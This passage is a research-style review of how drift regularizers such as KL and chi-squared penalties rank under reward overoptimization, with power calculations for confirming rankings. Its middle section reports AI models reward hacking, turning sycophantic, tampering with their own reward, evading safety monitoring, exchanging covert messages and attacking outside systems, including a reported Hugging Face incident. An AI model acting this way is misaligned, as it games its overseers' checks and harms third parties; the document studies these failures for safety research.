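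A fairly small experiment could test this. Researchers could rerun the original comparison of DPO with the mixed chi-squared penalty, using the same summaries and 1-billion-parameter policy, but this time draw the pairs from the current policy and tune $\beta$ separately for each method. Running the experiment once with a fixed proxy and once with fresh labels would show whether the ranking depends on relabeling. A test under PPO would be harder to interpret, because researchers would first have to decide whether to apply the chi-squared penalty per token or per response.

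## Long runs and published accounts of large-scale training

How regularizers rank also depends on when training stops. Most of the testbed runs last a few hundred to a few thousand steps, and the order of two regularizers can reverse between step 400 and step 1,000.

A regularizer can delay the gold score's peak, and it can change the peak's height. Let the gold score at step $t$ be

$$G(t) = H\,(2x - x^2), \qquad x = t/T$$

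so that it peaks at height $H$ at step $T$. Suppose training without a regularizer has $H = 1$ and $T = 200$. Regularizer A only slows the policy down, which gives $H = 1$ and $T = 400$. Regularizer B slows it further but also steers it away from some of the proxy's errors, which gives $H = 1.3$ and $T = 1{,}000$. These curves are schematic and don't come from data.

| Step | Gold score under A | Gold score under B |
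|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 460 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 600 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | −1.25 | 1.30 |

The curves cross at about step 485. The main runs by Raychev and colleagues last about 460 steps, so A would rank first in a comparison of that length.

At step 400, A is at its peak gold score of 1.0, while training without a regularizer has fallen back to 0, which makes A look even better. But a developer who keeps the best checkpoint of each run gets 1.0 either way, and A takes twice as many steps to get there. Gao and colleagues found the reverse KL penalty equivalent to early stopping in much the same way.

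A slower curve makes the peak easier to find. The gold score stays within 5% of its peak for about 179 steps under A and 89 steps without a regularizer, so a developer who evaluates every 100 steps could miss the shorter window.

### Rubric Dropout

Some regularizers leave the peak roughly where it was and slow the fall after it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied one of these in *Rubric Dropout*. Their reward is a rubric score, the weighted share of criteria that a language-model judge marks as met. They trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO on medical and science prompts, using GPT-4o mini as the proxy judge.

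Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to prompts from a different benchmark. Yang and colleagues used the gold judge only for evaluation because it costs 20 times as much per token.

With the 8-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science prompts, the gold score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. The gold score also peaked and then declined for both smaller policies.

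The proposed remedy removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced list, so their rewards remain comparable, and evaluation always uses the full list. This is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as a fixed template with tidy headings, from earning a reward every time.

The arithmetic shows which responses this affects. Let $w_k\delta_k$ be a response's lead over the other responses to the same prompt on criterion $k$, including the criterion's weight. If training drops each criterion with probability $f$, the response's total lead has

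$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

With $f = 0.5$, a response that leads by 4 on a single criterion has an average lead of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. A response that leads by 0.5 on each of eight criteria has the same average lead, but a standard deviation of only 0.7. Dropout therefore makes the reward for one-criterion tricks noisier, which should slow the policy in learning them. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

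The table compares training on the full rubric with 50% dropout. The late score is the average gold score over steps 400 to 600.

| Prompts | Policy | Peak, full rubric (%) | Peak, dropout (%) | Late, full rubric (%) | Late, dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8B | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4B | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7B | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
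| Science | 8B | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout leads by an average of about 1 point at the peak and about 3 points late in training. In a wider comparison on medical prompts with the largest policy, Yang and colleagues tried five dropout rates and a rival method that gives more weight to the most discriminating criteria. The best checkpoints from these runs scored between 30.6% and 31.5%, compared with 31.2% for the full rubric. The late scores ranged from 27.0% for the rival method to 30.1% for 50% dropout. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how much each run's score falls after its peak.

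Dropout kept its lead when Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs from 600 steps, about 1.3 passes through the training data, to two full passes. The shorter runs could not rule out that dropout only postponed the collapse. On science prompts, the runs with and without dropout all peaked near step 200, so dropout did not delay the peak there either.

As with the ensembles, the gain mostly helps a developer who can't tell where the peak is.

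Most of these differences come from a single run per setting. Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice with the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts, and the late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric. The three-point lead in the table comes from the better run.

The same pair of runs affects a second comparison. A variant that drops similar criteria together, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same exploit, beat ordinary dropout in all six settings. In the medical setting with 4 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues report the later pair of runs, in which the variant led by 2.8 points. In the earlier pair, it trailed by 1.1 points.

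The gold judge is itself a model, and no human graded the responses. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the judge would shift its curve without making it fall while the proxy's rises. However, a bias that changes as the policy changes could cause that divergence. They also don't give a setting for a KL penalty, so it is unclear how dropout would compare with a well-tuned penalty.

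### What developers have published about limits on drift

Many published recipes for training reasoning models build on GRPO. Its original version, from DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning, includes a KL penalty measured from the reference policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually places this penalty in the loss, and that developers also use it when they train on checkable answers without a reward model.

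*DAPO* (2025), an open training system that later recipes copied, removed the KL penalty. So did *Magistral* (2025) from the French developer Mistral, *QwenLong-L1* (2025), *UloRL* (2025), and *Olmo 3* (2025) from the Allen Institute for AI. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept it.

| Recipe | KL penalty | Task or reward | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | removed | checkable answers | a policy learning long reasoning will move far from its start anyway |
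| *Magistral* | removed | reasoning tasks | the policy diverges regardless, and a second copy of the model costs compute |
| *QwenLong-L1* | removed | reasoning over long documents | more exploration |
| *UloRL* | removed | checkable answers, very long outputs | follows DAPO |
| *Olmo 3* | removed | checkable answers, including code tests | freer updates, with no overoptimization as a result |
| *Scaling Up RL* | kept, with periodic resets of the reference policy | reasoning tasks | stable training over long runs |

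*DAPO* argues that a penalty on distance from the initial model makes sense in preference training, where developers want to change the model's behavior without moving it far from where it started. Training a model to reason at length changes its responses so much that the same penalty gets in the way. *DAPO* also avoids learned reward models because policies exploit them, and instead gives a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

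These recipes therefore provide little evidence about how regularizers would rank in training against a learned reward model. A rule that compares an answer with the known solution doesn't make the kind of error examined in the testbed, where the proxy gives a rare bad response a huge score.

Accuracy can still decline late in training when rewards are checkable. *ARMOR* (2026) describes reasoning runs in which the training reward keeps increasing while validation accuracy collapses, and its method continues from a checkpoint already trained with DAPO. This conflicts with the report on Olmo 3, where removing the penalty caused no overoptimization. Run length might explain the difference, since a short run can end before the decline starts, but the tasks and models differ too.

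*ARMOR* also suggests that restoring the standard reverse KL penalty may not be enough, because the policy can still collapse onto a narrow set of high-reward patterns. Other researchers have used different divergences in GRPO, but mostly to keep responses varied or encourage exploration, not to address the late decline.

Some KL penalties only keep the policy close to the data it is reusing. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used GRPO with such a penalty, measured from the policy that generated the current batch, in small models trained from scratch. Without the penalty, the models' errors increased during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty would not stop the policy from drifting a long way over many batches.

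Periodic resets of the reference policy allow the same kind of drift, but more slowly. Suppose the penalty lets the policy move 5 nats from its reference before each reset. For repeated rounds of labels, Gao and colleagues assumed that distances, measured as the square root of KL, add up. Under that assumption, ten such moves in the same direction would put the policy about 500 nats from its starting point. A developer can therefore report a KL penalty and still train a policy that ends very far from the original model.

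*GRPO-Guard* (2025), on diffusion and flow-matching models, notes that a strong KL penalty toward the supervised policy reduces overoptimization but can slow improvement in both the proxy score and true performance. Regularizer A in the schematic example has the same effects.

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with both rule-based rewards and learned reward models, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). In the first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models to prevent reward hacking and used only rules, such as matching answers and running code. It added preference models for helpfulness and safety in a later stage, after the model had learned to reason.

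*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the clearest account by a large developer of a learned reward model failing in this way. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness reward model, the policy exploited it, and performance on complex reasoning tasks declined. This resembles the curve seen in gold-model testbeds, with reasoning performance in place of the gold score. A testbed might have caught the failure if its gold model had checked the reasoning, but a gold model trained on the same preferences as the reward model would probably have shared its biases.

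DeepSeek also relied on transfer from a smaller model. Preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model gave it the confidence to scale up to 660 billion parameters. That is a 22-fold increase, much larger than the fivefold difference between the two policies that Gao and colleagues compared. However, the published account covers the training method as a whole and doesn't report whether two regularizers ranked the same at both sizes.

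R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained only with rule-based rewards, took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or about 101,000 GPU-hours. Most methods in AlpacaFarm took less than 16 GPU-hours. Much of the difference comes from model size, so GPU-hours don't measure how much further the policy moved, but they give a rough idea of the gap in scale between the testbeds and large training runs.

### Sycophancy and goblins at OpenAI

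OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about reward failures than about regularizers. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and sometimes fueled their anger or urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling it back three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's increased sycophancy to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the adjustments together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

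Neither account mentions a drift penalty, and adding one would probably not have fixed the problem, because a stronger penalty slows the move toward flattery but can't reverse it. Suppose the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering response and the feedback reward adds 0.6 times its weight. The total is −0.4 at a weight of 1, so training makes flattery rarer, but +0.2 at a weight of 2, so training makes it more common. At a weight of 2, the exact reverse KL solution multiplies the odds of the flattering response by 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 1.6 when $\beta$ is 0.4.

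A gold-model testbed could have shown the failure only if the gold model scored flattery lower than users did. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the user tests.

A gold model fitted to quick user ratings would have had the same bias as those tests. A better design might have used the primary reward alone as the gold score and checked whether training on the new mixture lowered that score. OpenAI doesn't report running this test.

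OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a smaller failure that built up over several model generations. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, a reward for the "Nerdy" personality scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same problem without those words.

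Responses in the Nerdy style made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks that using its own models' outputs as supervised fine-tuning data helped spread it further. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, had the habit too.

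OpenAI doesn't mention a drift penalty here either, but the choice of penalty might have mattered in this case, because chi-squared penalizes a rare response becoming common far more than reverse KL does. For example, if the share of responses with an odd word rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chi-squared penalty would be more than 13 times the reverse KL penalty at the same $\beta$. Even so, a chi-squared penalty measured from the latest model would have let the habit grow a little with each generation.

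Most gold reward models would have missed the repeated goblin mentions because they score one answer at a time, and a single mention can be harmless or even charming, as OpenAI notes. In the testbed of Raychev and colleagues, scoring answers individually also missed that nearly all of a policy's stories opened with the same line. Counting words across thousands of responses would have found either problem quickly.

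### Reward hacking in production reinforcement learning

In 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers told a model how to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through training documents, and then trained it in some of the environments Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

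*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research all increased sharply as a result. Training on human feedback removed the misbehavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A gold reward model trained on ordinary conversations could therefore have rated the final model highly.

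Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems the models could pass by cheating. Because they also varied the KL penalty, their work gives more direct evidence about drift than the accounts by large developers.

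In one setting, the prompt described the ways to cheat but told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat for most of the penalty strengths tried ($\beta$ of 0, 0.005 and 0.02). In other runs with a 32-billion-parameter model and $\beta$ up to 0.1, the model learned to cheat faster when the penalty was weaker. In these experiments, the penalty mostly acted like regularizer A, delaying the exploit without reliably preventing it.

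The penalty may also have made the cheating harder to see. In two runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model cheated about as often under the stronger penalty, but its written reasoning failed to match its behavior much more often. Golechha and colleagues haven't run enough random seeds to claim this as a general effect. The model's average rate of misaligned behavior across six tests was also nearly the same with the penalty (4.3%) as without it (4.0%).

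In a number of long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero, and with further training the model learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. The smooth testbed curves don't suggest this pattern, and Golechha and colleagues don't know why it occurred. A researcher who stopped one of these runs during the collapse would have wrongly credited the regularizer in use with eliminating the cheating.

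A testbed could have detected the cheating itself if its gold score measured whether each program really solved the problem. A gap between that score and the training reward would have appeared as soon as the model learned to cheat. The testbed would not have revealed the misbehavior on other tasks, which Golechha and colleagues found much less consistently than Anthropic had. Neither of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models learned to cheat when it knew of the cheats only from training documents.

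In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. They think a real training run could plausibly look like this at a company that had not worked hard to prevent and detect reward hacking.

The resulting model attacked computer systems without authorization in simulated tests, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. The starting checkpoint never made unauthorized attacks. The trained model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader and no way to earn a high reward through misbehavior. According to one of the researchers, its misalignment is very hard to detect with ordinary behavioral tests.

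This case is difficult for a gold-model testbed because a high gold score on ordinary prompts would look reassuring. The score would have to come from the tasks on which the model cheats. The summary of the experiment doesn't mention a drift penalty. It recommends testing environments for flaws, monitoring training transcripts, and using techniques such as telling the model during training that cheating is allowed, which seems to stop the habit from spreading to other behavior.

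Other work from 2026 connects the problem to the length of training. According to Rogero, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety evaluation group, trained OpenAI's o3 model on conflicts between human instructions and the grading algorithm, and the model increasingly favored the grader as training progressed. Alibaba's Qwen team plotted a coding model's benchmark scores over training, with and without a block on known ways to cheat. When the team blocked certain commands, the model's agents tried others.

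In the most serious case, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Rogero reports that for more than two months beforehand, OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system to exchange messages, and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July, closed the gaps, and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

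Rogero doesn't mention a drift penalty. The usual testbed could not have produced this failure, because its policies only write responses for a judge to score and have no systems to break into. To show which penalty discourages such behavior, a regularizer comparison would have to give the policy tools and a realistic environment. Qi and colleagues simulated three recent incidents of this kind, and their deliberately trained model took part in all three. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking during training is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents.

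## How many ratings and runs it takes to confirm a ranking

The rise and fall of a curve is easier to confirm than a ranking because the changes are larger. In Huang and colleagues' chi-squared penalty experiment, DPO's win rate fell from 55.8% after one pass through the data to 38.0% after four. About 120 ratings of each policy would usually be enough to detect a fall that large. With both methods at their best settings, the mixed chi-squared penalty led DPO by 0.7 points. Confirming that lead would take about 40,000 ratings, even if raters compared the two policies' responses side by side.

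### Counting the ratings

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists. If raters prefer regularizer A's response to B's with probability $p$, the number of comparisons this takes is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

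A result has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from 50% to count as significant, and the 0.84 adds enough margin for 80% of experiments to reach that threshold. The table uses AlpacaFarm's crowdworker price of 30 cents per comparison.

| True win rate of A over B | Comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | $5,900 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $1,500 |
| 55% | 780 | $230 |
| 60% | 190 | $60 |

These figures are for head-to-head comparisons. Dubois and colleagues instead compared every method with the same OpenAI model, which is convenient when there are many methods but adds noise. Telling a 52% win rate against that model from a 50% one takes about 9,800 ratings per method, or 19,600 for two methods, which is four times as many as a direct comparison needs.

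Existing human and model checks are much smaller. The 80 comparisons in the audit by Raychev and colleagues could reliably detect only win rates of about 65% or higher. For *OPTune* (2024), a method for online preference tuning, eight student volunteers gave 200 ratings per pair of policies, enough at best to detect a win rate of about 60%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed language-processing papers from 2019 that mentioned human evaluation. None of the 86 papers that used human ratings to compare models chose its sample size with a power analysis, and only one of the others did.

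The formula also assumes that ratings are independent, but ratings of responses to the same prompt tend to agree. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into variance from the choice of prompts and variance from the noise in each answer. Collecting more ratings per prompt reduces only the second.

Suppose the share of raters who prefer A's response varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Confirming a 52% win rate then takes 4,900 prompts with one rating each, or 2,450 prompts with four ratings each, which is twice as many ratings. With fewer than about 1,630 prompts, no number of ratings is enough, so AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions could not confirm the lead. Preferences probably vary less across real prompts, which would reduce the extra ratings needed. But clustering can matter a lot in practice. Miller found that accounting for it tripled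 the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage.

Random rater errors pull the win rate toward 50%, so confirming a ranking takes more ratings. If A's response is better 52% of the time and raters pick the wrong response a quarter of the time, A wins 51% of comparisons, and the number of ratings needed rises from 4,900 to 19,600.

Raters also differ in taste, which matters when there are few of them. Suppose A's win rate is 52% on average but varies between raters with a standard deviation of 5 points. If 16 people share the 4,900 ratings, power drops from 80% to about 28%, and with 100 people it drops to about 63%. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found the same sharp drop in simulations that held the number of judgments fixed and reduced the number of annotators.

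### Counting the training runs

Human ratings compare two particular policies, but a regularizer produces a somewhat different policy each time a developer trains with it. Even a million ratings of the same two policies can't show whether A's policy won because of the regularizer or a lucky random seed.

If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, detecting a difference of $\delta$ takes about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs of each method, at the same power and significance as before. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, measured a standard deviation of 5 points and calculated that detecting a 2-point gain would take about 99 runs. It warns that $\sigma$ must be the spread between independent runs, not the spread between prompts, which researchers often report.

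Estimates of $\sigma$ vary widely. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 0.3 to 0.5 points for DPO and a variant. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times with SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy, and the win rates had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found 2.3 points over five runs of DPO, measured on grade-school math problems.

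| Source of the estimate | Standard deviation (points) | Runs per method, 2-point lead | Runs per method, 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | 1.4 | 8 | 2 |
| Li | 2.3 | 21 | 4 |
| Ackermann and colleagues (PPO) | 2.7 | 29 | 5 |
| *What Broke & Why* | 5.0 | 99 | 16 |

The smallest numbers are too low, because the formula treats $\sigma$ as known but a few runs give only a rough estimate of it. For the chi-squared comparison, the standard errors that Huang and colleagues report over three seeds imply standard deviations of about 2.3 points for the mixed penalty and 3.6 for DPO. With those standard deviations, confirming the 0.7-point lead would take about 290 runs of each method.

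Three seeds are common, but they can't establish much even when they agree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two ways of selecting prompts for DPO in three pairs of runs. The same one did better each time, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The exact test still gives a p-value of 0.25, the lowest possible with three pairs, because three coin flips all land the same way a quarter of the time. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs that all agree.

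Changing only the seed can also understate the variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents on three independent draws of data with eight seeds each. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data draw and unexplained differences between runs. Researchers using a gold-model testbed should therefore draw new comparisons and train a new proxy for each run.

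Li found that a seed-handling bug in a widely used training library made runs with different seeds identical, so the measured variation between them was zero. Other studies that use the same library may have the same bug.

Many researchers skip repeated training runs because they take too much compute. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calls them computationally prohibitive and repeats only the sampling of responses from the finished models. Resampling doesn't measure the variance between training runs, which can be larger than the sampling variance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found it to be roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report.

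A gold model makes ratings almost free, but it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. With eight runs per method and a standard deviation of 2 points, the testbed can reliably detect only leads of about 3.3 points or more, however many responses the gold model scores.

### What a high rank correlation can hide

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of $m$ methods:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

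where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. With eleven methods, swapping two neighbors adds only 2 to the sum. Two such swaps give $1 - 24/1320 = 0.98$, the correlation that AlpacaFarm reported. Five swaps still give 0.95. A list of five algorithms, each with two regularizers, plus one baseline could therefore have every pair of regularizers in the wrong order and still show a correlation of 0.95.

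Closely matched methods are also the most likely to swap places by chance. With 805 ratings of each method, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A method that is truly 5 points better would rank lower about 2% of the time. This rises to 21% for a true lead of 2 points and 34% for a lead of 1 point.

Rankings of DPO variants are unstable. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy five times with each of 20 versions of the DPO loss, and none was significantly better than ordinary DPO after correction for the number of comparisons. The best, ORPO, which combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning, led DPO by 4.1 points. But in *PORT* (2024), which tuned each method separately on the same kind of math problems, ORPO trailed DPO by 3.5 points.

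Li's result doesn't show that the variants are equally good. With five runs each and DPO's standard deviation of 2.3 points, the corrected test would usually miss a real lead of 3 or 4 points.

### Selection effects

More runs can make a comparison worse if researchers report only the best one. Suppose two regularizers are equally good, and each one's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a researcher trains the old one once and the new one several times, then reports the new one's highest score, the new one will probably look better.

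| Runs of the new regularizer | Average apparent lead (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |

This lead is entirely due to luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated the same effect on Chatbot Arena, where a company that privately tests many variants and publishes the best one gets an inflated score. Comparing methods by their best score from an equal number of runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because it favors the more variable method. In *Learning Where It Matters*, SimPO's standard deviation was 1.4 points and the proposed method's was 0.5. Reporting the best of five runs would inflate SimPO's score by about 1.6 points and the proposed method's by 0.6.

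Tuning one method more than another has the same effect. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, warn that earlier studies may have tuned their baselines too little. They add a regularizer to DPO that penalizes a drop in the probability of preferred responses only when it exceeds a limit. They searched 2 settings for DPO and 10 for the regularized version, each with up to eight learning rates, giving up to 16 and 80 combinations. On AlpacaEval 2, the regularized version scored 74.4% to DPO's 73.1% with a Llama model, and 67.4% to DPO's 67.8% with a Mistral model.

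Unequal tuning alone could produce a gain as large as the one on Llama. A win rate of 73% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If all the combinations were equally good and a researcher picked the winner by the same benchmark, the best of 16 would score 2.8 points too high on average and the best of 80 would score 3.9 points too high, a difference of 1.1 points. However, Chen and colleagues say the regularizer adds no significant improvement, and argue instead that it reaches the same performance with a smaller fall in the probability of preferred responses.

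Choosing the best checkpoint by gold score is in effect best-of-n sampling. The chosen checkpoint's score includes some luck, which researchers can remove by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and scoring it on another. This doesn't remove the gold model's own errors. If the gold model overrates a style that one regularizer encourages, choosing by gold score will also favor the checkpoints where that style is strongest.

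A ranking can flip within ten training steps. Raychev and colleagues trained one policy with a fine-tuned reasoning judge and another with the same judge before fine-tuning. The first policy had the higher peak gold rating, 803 to 542. It still led at step 450, 577 to 414, but trailed at step 460, 501 to 542. Averaging the ratings of several neighboring checkpoints would make the comparison depend less on any one of them.

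### A test of one ranking

A moderate-sized experiment could settle whether a gold model and human raters rank the reverse KL penalty and the mixed chi-squared penalty the same way. Online DPO suits this experiment because a chi-squared version of DPO already exists.

1. Researchers train policies of 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, drawing new pairs from the current policy throughout. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels picks the winners.
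2. Each regularizer gets ten tuning runs at each size, and the researchers choose its settings on prompts that they don't use again.
3. They then train each regularizer eight times at each size, with new comparisons and a new proxy every time.
4. Every run continues for twice as many steps as it took to reach the peak gold score. The researchers keep the peak checkpoint, chosen on separate prompts, and the final one.
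5. At least 100 raters compare the two regularizers' responses without knowing which is which, and the gold model scores the same responses.

Two model sizes are necessary because rankings can reverse with scale. In Li's experiments, SimPO scored 10 points below DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 2 points above it at 7 billion. Those experiments measured math accuracy rather than preferences, used the same fixed settings for both methods, and had effectively one run per method at the larger size.

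If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, 2,000 ratings on 2,000 different prompts give a head-to-head win rate with a standard error of 1.5 points. That is enough to detect a 55% win rate about 80% of the time. Two policy sizes and two checkpoints make four comparisons, so the whole test takes 8,000 ratings, or about $2,400, plus 40 tuning runs and 32 final runs. Adding reward model ensembles as a third method would triple the ratings to 24,000. Detecting a 52% win rate would take about 32 final runs per regularizer at each size and 11,000 ratings per comparison, and whether anyone could afford that would probably depend on the cost of training the larger policy.

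The ranking fails to transfer if the gold model puts one regularizer significantly ahead and the raters put the other significantly ahead. A weaker failure occurs if the gold model shows a lead of more than 5 points and the raters' 95% interval runs from 46.5% to 53.5%. In that case, the testbed has exaggerated the advantage but may still have the order right. If the gold model shows no significant difference, there is no ranking to test. Before training, researchers should fix these criteria and choose which of the four comparisons is the main result.

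The test replaces only the judge. Researchers would have to train a second set of policies on a proxy fitted to human comparisons to check whether the ranking also holds with human training labels. This would double the number of runs.
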